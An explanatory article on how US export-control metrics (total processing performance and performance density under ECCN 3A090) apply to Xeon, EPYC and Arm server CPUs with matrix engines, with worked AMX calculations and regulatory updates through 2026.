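# How US AI chip thresholds apply to high-core-count Xeon and Arm server CPUs

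## Server CPUs, matrix engines and the US chip controls

The United States restricts exports of the most powerful computing chips to China and a number of other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces these rules, bases them on chip specifications rather than product names. To find out whether a shipment needs a licence, an exporter calculates two numbers from a chip's specifications and compares them with fixed thresholds. BIS was targeting AI accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that companies buy in bulk to train and run AI models. The central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip that runs a server's operating system and most of its software, was an unlikely target.

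Server CPUs have become more likely to reach the US AI chip thresholds. Intel now builds a matrix engine into every core of its main server CPUs, and other designers are following. A matrix engine is a block of circuits for the arithmetic that AI models need most, and a CPU with one can score several times higher than the same CPU without it.

### Cores, cycles and operations

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Each core has its own arithmetic circuits, so a 192-core processor can work through 192 streams of instructions at once. A clock signal synchronizes the circuits, and each tick is called a cycle. A clock speed of 1 gigahertz (GHz) is a billion cycles a second. AMD lists its 192-core EPYC Embedded 9965 server processor with a base speed of 2.25 GHz and a boost speed of up to 3.7 GHz. At the base speed, the cores together run 192 × 2.25 billion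 = 432 billion cycles a second. The chip's computing performance also depends on how much work each core does per cycle.

The usual unit of work in AI is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. It counts as two operations. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which are made up of multiply-accumulates. Each number in the output matrix comes from taking a row of one input matrix and a column of the other, multiplying them pair by pair and summing the products. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices produces a million outputs, each requiring a thousand multiply-accumulates, for a total of a billion.

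CPU makers, unlike makers of AI accelerators, rarely advertise a peak figure in trillions of operations per second. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) calculate it by multiplying the operations a core can execute per cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. For the 432 core-gigahertz chip above, each additional multiply-accumulate a core can complete per cycle counts as two operations and adds 0.864 trillion operations per second to the chip's total. The result is a theoretical maximum that assumes good cooling, data already in the core's registers (its small internal stores) and no memory delays. CSET's analysts expect real programs to fall short of it, but they use it because the export thresholds are also based on theoretical peaks.

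The format in which a computer stores numbers also matters. Each format uses a fixed number of binary digits, or bits. Using fewer bits reduces precision or range but allows smaller circuits and requires moving less data. Four formats appear repeatedly in the calculations.

| Format | Bits | What it holds | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 8 | Whole numbers from −128 to 127 | Running trained AI models |
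| BF16 | 16 | Floating-point numbers with the range of FP32 but only two or three significant digits | Training and running AI models |
| FP32 | 32 | Floating-point numbers with about seven significant digits | General computing, graphics, some AI training |
| FP64 | 64 | Floating-point numbers with about sixteen significant digits | Scientific and engineering simulation |

The export metric multiplies operations per second by bit length. A bare count of operations would be misleading because a chip can usually perform more of them per second in a short format than in a long one. In its original chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) gave the example of 600 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations per second, which both come to 4800.

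### Scalar units, vector units and matrix engines

A scalar unit handles one pair of numbers per instruction. A vector unit applies one instruction to a row of numbers. On recent server chips that use x86, the instruction set Intel and AMD share, the row can be 512 bits long, enough for sixteen FP32 or sixty-four INT8 numbers. A matrix engine works on two-dimensional blocks of numbers, and its advantage comes from using each number it loads many times.

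Intel and AMD have defined a set of matrix instructions for future x86 processors, called the AI Compute Extensions (ACE). xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) explains that an ACE instruction takes two ordinary 512-bit registers and treats each as a 16-by-4 grid of 8-bit numbers. It combines every row of one grid with every row of the other, producing 256 results that each take four multiplications, or 1,024 multiplications in total. A vector instruction on the same two registers would perform only sixty-four, so the matrix instruction does sixteen times as many multiplications with the same input.

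This is arithmetic per instruction, but the export calculation needs arithmetic per second. The ACE specification lets designers build only enough multipliers for one row of results at a time, in which case the instruction takes longer and the chip's peak rate barely changes. Computing a processor's score therefore requires knowing how many multipliers execute these instructions, as well as which instructions it accepts.

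Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), which first appeared in the fourth generation of its Xeon Scalable server processors, take up more chip area than ACE. Intel describes AMX as a dedicated hardware block on the core with two components. The first is a set of eight two-dimensional registers, or tiles, each holding one kilobyte, enough for 1,024 INT8 values or 512 BF16 values. The second is the tile matrix multiplication unit (TMUL), which multiplies the values in the tiles. By xpu.pub's figures, an AMX unit occupies 12% of the CPU's area, counting its first- and second-level caches, and the multipliers account for about three quarters of that. ACE should add only about 3%, but xpu.pub expects its speed-up to be modest.

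Arm, the British company whose processor designs and instruction sets other firms license, has its own version, the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), which lets a group of ordinary cores share one matrix unit. *SMEPilot* (Chen and Chen, 2026) measured 2.92 trillion operations a second for two SME workers on 16-bit floating-point matrix work, 1.85 trillion for eight ordinary cores, and 4.27 trillion for the two groups together. The matrix unit therefore added nearly its full arithmetic capacity to that of the cores, but it added no memory bandwidth, because both use the same memory system. On a non-linear function of the kind that language models also need, SME was 4.1 times slower than the ordinary cores of an Apple M4 Pro.

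Those last two findings affect how to interpret an export score. When a language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time for a single user, the chip spends most of its time fetching the model's weights from memory, so a faster multiplier hardly helps. When the model processes a long prompt, the chip does enough arithmetic per byte for the matrix engine to speed up the work. A score based on the chip's peak rate doesn't reflect this difference, because the peak rate is the same in both cases.

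AMX is common in current server CPUs, while SME has so far appeared mainly in phones and personal computers. Chen and Chen do report SME support in newer versions of the Kunpeng 920, a Chinese server processor. AMD's x86 chips still use vector units for matrix operations. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* links AMD's first use of ACE to its upcoming Zen 7 core.

### Why vendors put matrix engines in CPUs

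Devoting chip area to a matrix engine makes sense only if customers want to run AI on the CPU. They mostly do not for training large models, where the CPU coordinates, often with four or more AI chips under it, and the accelerators do the arithmetic. The case for offloading work to an accelerator is weaker for inference, which is running a finished model to get answers. CSET's analysts point to the time lost moving data between chips while a user waits for a reply, and to the extra difficulty of writing code that offloads calculations. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* adds that many machines have no GPU, or only a weak one.

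Intel makes a similar sales case for AMX, that customers can run inference and some training on hardware they may already own. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advertises inference speed-ups of up to 76% in *Accelerate CPU-based AI inference workloads using Intel AMX on Amazon EC2* and reports that many organisations find the CPU more suitable after weighing cost and operational complexity. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, but there is also evidence of demand. CSET cites Naver, a South Korean cloud provider that was replacing Nvidia GPUs with Xeons for certain AI applications, and Alibaba Cloud, which has advertised fifth-generation Xeons as an alternative to dedicated AI chips for running models.

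*HiNa-MoE* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside the industry, compared a Xeon Gold 6430 with an Nvidia A6000 GPU on part of the open language model Mixtral-8x7B. The CPU stayed competitive at small and moderate batch sizes (the number of inputs processed together), and the GPU pulled ahead as batches grew. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights. The full set of blocks can exceed a GPU's memory, so the system has to keep copying weights from the CPU's memory. With few tokens per block, the copying can take more time than the GPU's faster calculation saves.

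Researchers at an institution the controls target have already published work on AI inference using Xeon matrix engines. Yang and colleagues are at the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha, one of 28 Chinese entities that BIS singled out for tighter restrictions in its October 2022 rule. BIS had listed the university years earlier over supercomputers it believed were used in nuclear explosive activities.

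### Several dies in one package

"Chip" is an imprecise word for a large server CPU, because the part that goes into the socket is often a package of several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon joined by fast links. In the EPYC 9005 series, each compute die has its own connection to an input/output die, which contains the memory controllers and the links to the rest of the machine (AMD, 2025). HotHardware's *AMD EPYC 9005 5th-Gen Turin Zen 5 CPUs Arrive* gives sixteen cores per compute die for the version with the densest cores. A 192-core model of that kind therefore has twelve compute dies, plus an input/output die with no cores.

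Which of the thirteen dies count toward the total area can affect whether the export controls cover the processor, because one of the two export metrics divides performance by die area.

### BIS and the October rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a five-character Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). BIS's *Classify your item* explains that the code narrows from left to right. In 3A090, the entry for advanced computing chips, the 3 stands for electronics, the A for physical goods such as equipment and components, and the last three digits for the particular entry. An exporter can ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out from the product's technical parameters, or request an official classification from BIS, so a company can be the first to judge how the rule applies to a CPU. Goods that fall under BIS's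 regulations but match no entry are labelled EAR99 and in most situations need no licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced 3A090 in October 2022 to limit China's access to chips useful for weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. The entry originally covered chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and that reached 4800 on a measure of operations per second times bit length. GPU designers disabled interconnect channels and computing cores and sold the weaker versions in China, while exporters complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning, so the same chip could yield different scores. In its October 2023 revision, BIS (2023) replaced the old measure with total processing performance (TPP) and gave criteria for calculating it. It also removed the data-transfer condition from the control thresholds and added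 performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, to stop buyers from matching one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. BIS also split the entry into an upper tier, 3A090.a, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. Chips in the lower tier could be exported to China after notice to BIS under a new License Exception NAC (Notified Advanced Computing).

Neither number depends on whether a chip is a GPU or a CPU. The 2023 revision exempts chips with a TPP below 4800 that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but a server CPU can hardly qualify. AMD, for example, describes the EPYC 9005 series in its data sheet as built for data-centre work, including AI. A processor that customers buy to run databases and websites can therefore score in the same range as a restricted AI chip, and CSET's analysts identified thirteen Xeon models that appeared to do so.

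It is harder to establish whether such a score makes a CPU a restricted chip than to establish the score itself. In 2022 BIS added a note to 3A090 listing the kinds of chip it includes, from GPUs to application-specific circuits, but the list omits CPUs. The drafters had clearly considered CPUs, because the same rule names them first among the chips under 3A991.p, a separate entry with a much lower threshold and lighter restrictions. CSET's analysts infer that BIS probably did not mean to control CPUs under 3A090, but they conclude that the rule as written requires a licence for any CPU over the thresholds.

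## How the rule calculates total processing performance and performance density

Whether a processor is over the thresholds depends on two formulas, which BIS sets out in the technical notes to 3A090:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. The applicable die area is the area of the logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in advanced chips. Deciding which dies qualify can take some work for a CPU built from a dozen or more.

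### Why BIS dropped "bits × TOPS"

The 2022 measure multiplied a chip's trillions of operations per second (TOPS) by bit length, but one commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that "operations" had no agreed meaning. A chip that performs 300 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 8-bit numbers scores 2400 if each multiply-accumulate counts as one operation and 4800 if it counts as two.

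Other commenters were unsure what the word covered. One pointed to a technical note that mentioned bit-manipulation and bitwise operations, and asked whether BIS meant to include any kind of data processing. BIS replied that it had not aimed the controls at telecommunications equipment, but did not answer the general question. Another commenter asked how to score programmable chips, which cannot calculate anything until someone configures them, and suggested a practical manual. BIS considered writing one with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, but decided to simplify the calculation in the rule instead.

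The new measure keeps the 4800 threshold but counts only multiply-accumulates. CPUs spend much of their time comparing values, moving data and working out memory addresses, and none of that work adds to TPP. A CPU's TPP comes from its vector units and, if it has one, its matrix engine.

### The terms of the TPP formula

The formula includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. Vendors usually count the same way, so the TOPS figure on a data sheet normally corresponds to 2 × MacTOPS. An exporter who starts from that figure only needs to multiply it by the bit length, since doubling it again would give twice the correct score.

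BIS uses the bit length of the longest input to the multiplication, so multiplying a 16-bit number by an 8-bit one counts as 16. The length of the running total doesn't affect this. Chips that multiply 8-bit numbers commonly add the products into a 32-bit total, because the sum soon becomes too large for eight bits, but the bit length is still 8. Using 32 by mistake would quadruple the score.

The exporter then adds up the scores of all the processing units on the chip. For a CPU with 60 identical cores, the total is 60 times the score of one core. MacTOPS is a theoretical peak, so the exporter makes no deduction for real-world delays. The peak depends on clock speed, and a CPU has several advertised clock speeds to choose from.

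Most chips handle more than one number format, and their TPP can differ between formats. The exporter calculates TPP for each format and compares the highest result with the thresholds. Adding the scores for different formats, such as INT8 and BF16, would be wrong.

Some AI chips can skip multiplications by zero, so a vendor may advertise a higher rate for sparse matrices, which contain many zeros, than for dense ones. BIS uses the dense rate, the rate when the chip performs every multiplication.

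TPP measures a single chip, so BIS treats a server with two CPUs that score 3000 each as having two chips at 3000, not one at 6000. A commenter on the 2022 rule asked how its limit of 4800 fit with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), an older export metric for computers that is based on 64-bit floating-point speed. BIS answered that APP measures the combined performance of several chips, while 3A090 applies to each chip alone, and acknowledged that the same computer could exceed both limits.

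### A worked example

A hypothetical data-centre chip has 150 identical processing units running at 2 GHz. In INT8, each unit completes 1,000 multiply-accumulates per cycle, or 2 trillion per second, so the whole chip completes 300 trillion per second, or 300 MacTOPS. Multiplying by 2 gives the 600 TOPS its data sheet would show, and multiplying that by 8 bits gives a TPP of 4800.

The chip is slower in the longer formats:

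| Format | Multiply-accumulates per unit per cycle | MacTOPS | 2 × MacTOPS | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 8 | 4800 |
| BF16 | 400 | 120 | 240 | 16 | 3840 |
| FP32 | 50 | 15 | 30 | 32 | 960 |

INT8 gives the highest score, so the chip's TPP is 4800. If the vendor also advertised 1,200 TOPS for sparse matrices, the TPP would stay the same.

Suppose the chip has 900 square millimetres of applicable die area. Its performance density is then 4800 ÷ 900 = 5.33. The density doesn't affect this chip's classification, because a TPP of 4800 is enough to put a chip in the upper tier of 3A090 at any density. If the vendor disabled one processing unit, which contributes 2 × 2 × 8 = 32 to the total, the chip's TPP would drop to 4768, and the exporter would have to consider both TPP and performance density.

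### The two tiers

BIS defines the upper tier, 3A090.a, by two alternative tests. A chip falls into it with either:

- a TPP of 4800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

The lower tier, 3A090.b, also has two alternative tests:

- a TPP of 2400 or more but less than 4800, and a performance density of 1.6 or more but less than 5.92; or
- a TPP of 1600 or more, and a performance density of 3.2 or more but less than 5.92.

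The second test for the lower tier has no upper limit on TPP, so a chip with a TPP of 5000 and a performance density of 4 meets the tests for both tiers. This doesn't help an exporter who would prefer the lower tier, because BIS bars data-centre chips that meet the upper-tier parameters from License Exception NAC, the notification route for lower-tier chips.

The following table combines the four tests for a chip designed or marketed for data centres.

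| TPP | Density below 1.6 | Density 1.6 to below 3.2 | Density 3.2 to below 5.92 | Density 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| 1600 to below 2400 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| 2400 to below 4800 | Outside 3A090 | Lower tier | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| 4800 or more | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |

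A TPP above 1600 or 2400 is therefore not enough by itself to bring a chip under 3A090, but a TPP of 4800 is. Chips outside 3A090 may still need a licence under another entry, such as 3A991.p, which has a much lower threshold.

With one of its 150 units disabled, the invented chip has a TPP of 4768 and a density of 5.30, so it moves to the lower tier. If its die were 800 square millimetres instead of 900, the same 149 units would have a density of 5.96 and the chip would stay in the upper tier. To leave 3A090 altogether, the 900-square-millimetre version would need a TPP below 2400, which means running no more than 74 units.

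### What performance density adds

BIS added performance density in 2023 after learning that some chips below the original limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. A limit on TPP alone is also easy to work around. Three chips with a TPP of 1600 each total 4800, so a buyer who can link them efficiently has roughly the arithmetic capacity of one restricted chip. If each chip has an area of 250 square millimetres, its performance density is 6.4, which puts it in the upper tier under the 2023 rule.

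The performance density thresholds apply only to chips with a TPP of at least 1600. Four chips with a TPP of 1200 each add up to 4800, but 3A090 covers none of them, however small and dense they are. A buyer who uses these smaller chips needs more of them, and more connections between them, to reach the same total.

Density also allows a chip to leave the controls by being larger. Rearranging the formula gives the area at which a chip with a given TPP changes tier:

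| TPP | Upper tier up to about | Lower tier up to about | Outside 3A090 above about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 270 mm² | 500 mm² | 500 mm² |
| 2000 | 338 mm² | 625 mm² | 625 mm² |
| Just under 2400 | 405 mm² | 750 mm² | 750 mm² |
| 2400 | 405 mm² | 1,500 mm² | 1,500 mm² |
| 4000 | 676 mm² | 2,500 mm² | 2,500 mm² |

This apparent loophole isn't obviously attractive for an AI accelerator, because the extra silicon costs money and a buyer assembling a large cluster would pay for it in every chip.

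Even in a server CPU with AMX, the matrix engine takes up only a small part of each core. Most of the rest holds circuits that a CPU needs but that add little or nothing to its TPP, so a server CPU will tend to have a lower performance density than an accelerator with the same TPP.

For such chips, the most important threshold is a TPP of 2400. A processor just below it is outside 3A090 if its applicable area is more than about 750 square millimetres, but at 2400 it would need more than 1500. A small increase in clock speed or core count can therefore bring a large CPU into the lower tier even if its density hardly changes. An error in the area matters just as much. At a TPP of 2000, a processor with 600 square millimetres of applicable area has a density of 3.33 and is in the lower tier, while one with 700 has a density of 2.86 and is outside.

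### The exclusion for chips outside data centres

Note 2 to 3A090 excludes chips that have a TPP below 4800 and are not designed or marketed for use in data centres. A desktop processor with a TPP of 3000 would be outside the entry whatever its performance density. BIS added the note so that the wider 2023 thresholds would not cover more non-data-centre chips as those chips became faster.

A chip must meet both conditions to qualify for the exclusion. A gaming chip with a TPP of 5000 is still in 3A090.a, although the 2023 rule made it eligible for License Exception NAC, unlike a data-centre chip with the same score. The first condition covers both design and marketing, so a company that designs a chip for workstations but advertises it for data centres cannot rely on the exclusion.

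This makes sales material relevant to the classification. In corrections to the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) required exporters who use NAC to state a chip's TPP and performance density in their notice. They must also attach a data sheet or other document showing what the designer intended the chip for and how the company markets it. Two processors with identical silicon could have different classifications if the vendor sells one for desktops and the other for servers.

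### Changes up to December 2026

BIS has since also used TPP to decide how it reviews licence applications. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), published in January, uses the definition of TPP from the 3A090 technical notes and adds a threshold of 21,000. Applications to export chips below that threshold to China or Macau now get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if the chip's memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second and the applicant meets a list of conditions. This does not raise the threshold for needing a licence. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 10,000 remains in the upper tier, but its exporter has a better chance of approval.

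One condition is that an independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chip's technical capabilities, including its TPP, before export. The laboratory may test a representative sample from each batch. Exporters normally calculate TPP from specifications, so it is unusual to require someone other than the vendor to check it.

The most recent amendment took effect on 19 November 2026. The summary of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) lists new restrictions on overseas data centres, licence requirements for five more countries and the formal repeal of an earlier AI chip rule. It lists no changes to the TPP and density formulas or to the tier boundaries, and neither does *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm's overview of the amendment.

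The November rule also introduces a TPP threshold for data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is equivalent to 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4800. Unlike the thresholds in 3A090, this one applies to the combined TPP of many chips, and it can count several data centres together if they operate as a single network.

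BIS has also changed who may rely on a calculated score. A chip's designer usually knows its TPP, but the foundry that makes it may not. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) notes that contracts can prevent foundries from analysing a customer's design files, and that performance is hard to judge from those files anyway. Another company may also later package the die into a product that exceeds the thresholds. BIS was concerned that designers acting for Chinese buyers could understate a chip's performance without the foundry being able to tell.

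When a foundry or packaging company exports certain advanced logic chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that they belong in 3A090.a unless the exporter can overcome the presumption. One of several ways to do so is for the chip to come from a designer that BIS has approved. Other designers could qualify temporarily if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain other countries and agreed to report information through the foundry. BIS (2026) later let them qualify without applying for approval until 31 December 2026, instead of 13 April. The November rule narrowed the routes for designers in destinations that need a licence for advanced chips.

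The presumption should make little difference to the main US server CPU vendors. Intel, AMD and Amazon were all on the first list of approved designers, so a foundry making their processors has a way to overcome it. Whether those processors meet 3A090's performance thresholds still depends on their TPP and performance density.

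## Peak operations per cycle in Intel AMX

The peak rate of a Xeon core with AMX depends on the size of its tiles and how often it can start a new tile multiplication. Intel publishes both figures.

### One tile multiplication

A program that uses AMX first sets the shape of the tile registers. It then loads a block of each input matrix into its own tile and runs the tile multiply instruction, which multiplies the two blocks and adds the result to a third tile. It repeats this for as many blocks as the calculation needs, then stores the third tile in memory.

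A full tile has 16 rows of 64 bytes. An INT8 value takes one byte, so the first input tile holds a block of 16 rows by 64 columns. The second holds a block of 64 rows by 16 columns, which fits in the same space because software packs four values from each column side by side. Multiplying the two blocks gives a 16 by 16 block of results, and each of the 256 results takes 64 multiply-accumulates. One instruction therefore performs 256 × 64 = 16,384 multiply-accumulates.

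In an update to its optimisation manual for programmers, Intel (2023) lists a throughput of 16 cycles and a latency of 52 cycles for this instruction. A core can start a new tile multiplication every 16 cycles, although each one takes 52 cycles to finish. The peak rate depends on the first number because several multiplications can be in progress at once:

16,384 ÷ 16 = 1,024 multiply-accumulates per cycle = 2,048 operations per cycle

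Dividing by the latency instead would give about 630 operations per cycle, less than a third of the correct figure.

The eight tile registers are enough to sustain this rate. *Tensor Processing Primitives* (2021) describes a common arrangement in which four tiles collect results and the other four hold inputs, two from each matrix. The program runs four multiplications, one for each pairing of inputs, which takes 64 cycles. By the time it returns to the first result tile, the earlier multiplication into that tile has had time to finish. Loading four new input tiles takes 32 cycles at Intel's listed rate of one every 8 cycles, so the loads fit within those 64 cycles if the data is in a nearby cache.

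BF16 values are two bytes each, so a row holds 32 of them instead of 64. Each result takes 32 multiply-accumulates, and the instruction performs 8,192 in total. Over 16 cycles, that is 512 multiply-accumulates, or 1,024 operations, per cycle.

Intel's published totals match both results. For Sapphire Rapids, the fourth-generation Xeon that introduced AMX, Intel's *Performance Index* (2026) lists peaks of 2,048 INT8 operations and 1,024 BF16 operations per cycle per core. *DECA* (2025), a proposal for a circuit next to each core that decompresses language-model weights, also gives the BF16 limit as 512 multiply-accumulates per cycle.

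The two publications count operations differently. *DECA* counts a multiply-accumulate as one floating-point operation, so using its 512 as the operation count would give half the correct TPP. Intel describes its figures as "matrix multiply + accumulate operations", but the tile arithmetic shows that they already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations.

### The constant for an AMX core

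At 1 GHz, a core with AMX can perform 2.048 trillion INT8 operations per second. Multiplying by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 16.384. The BF16 result is the same, because the core performs half as many operations on numbers twice as long.

| Format | Multiply-accumulates per instruction | Operations per cycle | Bit length | TPP per core at 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 16,384 | 2,048 | 8 | 16.384 |
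| BF16 | 8,192 | 1,024 | 16 | 16.384 |

The scores match because a tile row always holds 64 bytes, or 512 bits. The number of values in a row multiplied by their bit length is therefore always 512. Each instruction produces 256 results in 16 cycles, so the score per cycle is 2 × 256 × 512 ÷ 16 = 16,384 for every format. Dividing by 1,000 converts this to TPP at 1 GHz, since a billion cycles a second is a thousandth of a trillion.

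A Xeon's TPP from AMX is therefore 16.384 times its core-gigahertz, which is the number of cores multiplied by the clock speed in GHz. A hypothetical 60-core processor at 2 GHz has 120 core-gigahertz and a TPP of about 1966. This calculation doesn't determine which clock speed to use for a real processor.

The calculation should use physical cores rather than threads. Many Xeons can run two threads on each core, so a 60-core processor may appear to software as 120 processors. The two threads on a core share one AMX unit, and Intel warns that running AMX work on both can reduce the core's overall performance.

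### Comparison with vector units

Without AMX, the same core would rely on its vector units. Each 512-bit unit can multiply 64 pairs of INT8 values per cycle. A core with two units completes 128 multiply-accumulates, or 256 operations, per cycle, matching Intel's figure for INT8 without AMX. Multiplying by 8 bits gives 2,048 per cycle, or a TPP of 2.048 per core-gigahertz. FP32 gives the same score, with 64 operations per cycle at 32 bits each.

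AMX thus raises a core's score eightfold. The hypothetical 60-core processor would have a TPP of only about 246 using its vector units alone. Both figures assume two vector units per core. In the third to fifth generations of Xeon Scalable, CSET found one 512-bit multiply-accumulate unit per core in the low-end Bronze models and two in the rest, so a Bronze core's vector score is 1.024 per core-gigahertz.

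Some descriptions of AMX give a speed-up of 16 times rather than eight. *Tensor Processing Primitives* compares 1,024 operations per cycle for BF16 on AMX with 64 for FP32 on the vector units. This comparison is fair for a programmer who can switch to BF16, but the total processing performance (TPP) calculation halves the gain because BF16 has half the bit length of FP32.

*Intel AMX (Advanced Matrix Extension) Explained (Introduction)*, a tutorial by OmoriYu (2025) on the blog of the software company Fixstars, also gives a ratio of 16. It compares AMX with 16-bit vector arithmetic, so the difference in bit length can't explain the figure. OmoriYu seems to have counted each vector unit at half speed. Two units that each handle 32 pairs of 16-bit numbers per cycle perform 128 operations, not 64, which brings the ratio back to eight.

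### Whether to add the two rates

A core with AMX still has its vector units, which can also multiply INT8 values. Adding their rate of 2.048 to the AMX rate of 16.384 would give 18.432 per core-gigahertz, an increase of 12.5%.

There is a reasonable argument for adding the vector units' operations to the AMX rate. The formula covers all processing units on the chip and is based on their theoretical maximum. If the vector units can work during a tile multiplication, the core's maximum is higher than the AMX rate alone. However, the formula doesn't specify whether a core is one processing unit or whether its matrix engine and vector units count separately.

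It is doubtful that a core can reach the full sum of its AMX and vector peaks, because Intel's diagram of the core places AMX and one of the two 512-bit vector units behind the same execution port, the channel through which the core sends instructions to a group of circuits. A new tile multiplication starts only once every 16 cycles, so vector instructions may fit in between, but Intel's throughput table lists each AMX instruction only on its own. Intel also warns in its manual that other work on the same core can slow an AMX thread more than a programmer might expect. If AMX and only the vector unit on the other port could run at full speed together, the total would be 17.408.

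Adding the matrix unit's peak to the cores' peak is easier to defend for Arm's SME, because the matrix unit is outside the ordinary cores and Chen and Chen measured little loss when the two worked together.

Intel treats the two rates as alternatives, comparing 2,048 operations "with AMX" to 256 without. CSET's method uses a single figure for operations per core per cycle and doesn't discuss combining them. The AMX rate alone is the better default because Intel publishes it as the core's peak, while 18.432 is an upper bound. The choice affects how many core-gigahertz a processor needs to reach each TPP threshold:

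| TPP threshold | Two vector units only | AMX only | AMX plus two vector units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 781 | 97.7 | 86.8 |
| 2400 | 1,172 | 146.5 | 130.2 |
| 4800 | 2,344 | 293.0 | 260.4 |

A processor with an AMX score between about 2133 and 2400 would reach the 2400 threshold only if its vector rate counted too. The corresponding ranges are about 1422 to 1600 for the 1600 threshold and about 4267 to 4800 for the 4800 threshold. An exporter whose chip falls in one of these ranges has good reason to ask BIS for a classification.

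### Measured performance

Intel ran a matrix-multiplication microbenchmark on a server with two pre-production Sapphire Rapids processors. The AMX version ran about 7.8 times as fast as the version using INT8 vector instructions, close to the theoretical ratio of eight.

This ratio between two programs sets an upper limit on the AMX version's share of its peak but does not measure that share directly. The vector version cannot have exceeded 256 operations per cycle, so if both versions ran at the same clock speed, the AMX version reached at most about 1,997, or 97.5% of its peak. If the vector version fell short of its own peak, the AMX share was lower.

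The test conditions favoured AMX. Intel multiplied a 32 by 512 matrix by a 512 by 32 matrix. Together the two inputs take up only 32 kilobytes and fit in the core's 48-kilobyte first-level data cache, so the program had little need to wait for main memory. Intel also rearranged the second matrix into the packed layout before starting the timer, while a real program may have to spend time on that step.

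OmoriYu tested AMX with OpenBLAS, a library of matrix routines, and found that it was 11.7 times as fast as the vector instructions on one core but only twice as fast on 112 cores. The single-core result exceeds the theoretical ratio of eight for equal bit lengths, so the vector version must have used a longer number format or run further below its peak than AMX did. OmoriYu attributes the smaller gain on 112 cores to factors such as clock speed and how well the software was optimised. Neither ratio directly measures how much of the AMX peak the program used.

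With a small batch, a tile multiplication does fewer useful operations per cycle than the peak, however well the code is optimised. *DECA* covers the case of a language model generating its next token, where each item in the batch takes up one row of the input tile. The multiplication takes 16 cycles however many of the tile's 16 rows are in use. In BF16, a single item gives 32 useful multiply-accumulates per cycle, or 6.25% of the peak of 512. Four items give 25%, and only a batch of 16 fills the tile. Waiting for the model's weights to arrive from memory can reduce the rate further.

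None of this lowers a processor's TPP, because BIS uses the theoretical peak. A measured score would depend on the test. The same AMX unit could score 6.25% of its peak with a batch size of one and far more with a larger batch. An exporter could stay under a threshold by testing with a slow program, and a buyer could later run a faster one. The theoretical peak stays the same unless someone changes the hardware or its settings.

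AMX may be off when a program starts, but this doesn't change the chip's maximum. On Linux, OmoriYu's example has to request permission from the operating system to use the tile registers, and any buyer can add that request.

### Formats in later generations

Intel has added formats to AMX since Sapphire Rapids, but they don't appear to increase the score per cycle. The June 2026 edition of Intel's reference for new instructions (Intel, 2026) lists FP16 support from Granite Rapids, the performance-core version of Xeon 6. FP16 is a 16-bit floating-point format with more precision than BF16 but a smaller range. It fills a tile as BF16 does, so it gives the same 16.384 if the instruction also takes 16 cycles. OmoriYu's table has a question mark beside that figure for FP16.

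Granite Rapids D, a related processor, adds instructions for complex numbers. The real and imaginary parts of each number are FP16 values, so a row holds 16 complex numbers. One instruction calculates the real part of a product and another calculates the imaginary part, and each part takes two multiplications. Each instruction therefore performs 32 multiplications per result, the same as an ordinary FP16 instruction, so the score doesn't change if the timing is the same.

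FP8 is more likely to cause confusion because AI accelerator vendors often advertise it as doubling their speed, but the doubling is relative to 16-bit formats. AMX already handles 8-bit integers at twice the BF16 rate, so FP8 at the INT8 rate would again give 16.384. Intel's FP8 instructions can also multiply numbers in two different 8-bit layouts, but the longest input is still 8 bits. If a processor ran FP8 at only the BF16 rate, its FP8 score would be half as high, and INT8 would still determine its TPP.

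Intel had also planned TF32, a reduced-precision version of FP32 that occupies 32 bits in a tile. A row would hold 16 values, and the usual 16-cycle timing would give 512 operations per cycle. That equals a total processing performance (TPP) of 16.384 per core per GHz if the bit length counts as 32. In July 2025, TechSpot's *Intel Diamond Rapids server CPU with up to 192 cores* reported a leak that listed both TF32 and FP8 for Diamond Rapids, the next Xeon generation. Intel removed TF32 from its reference in June 2026 but kept the FP8 instructions.

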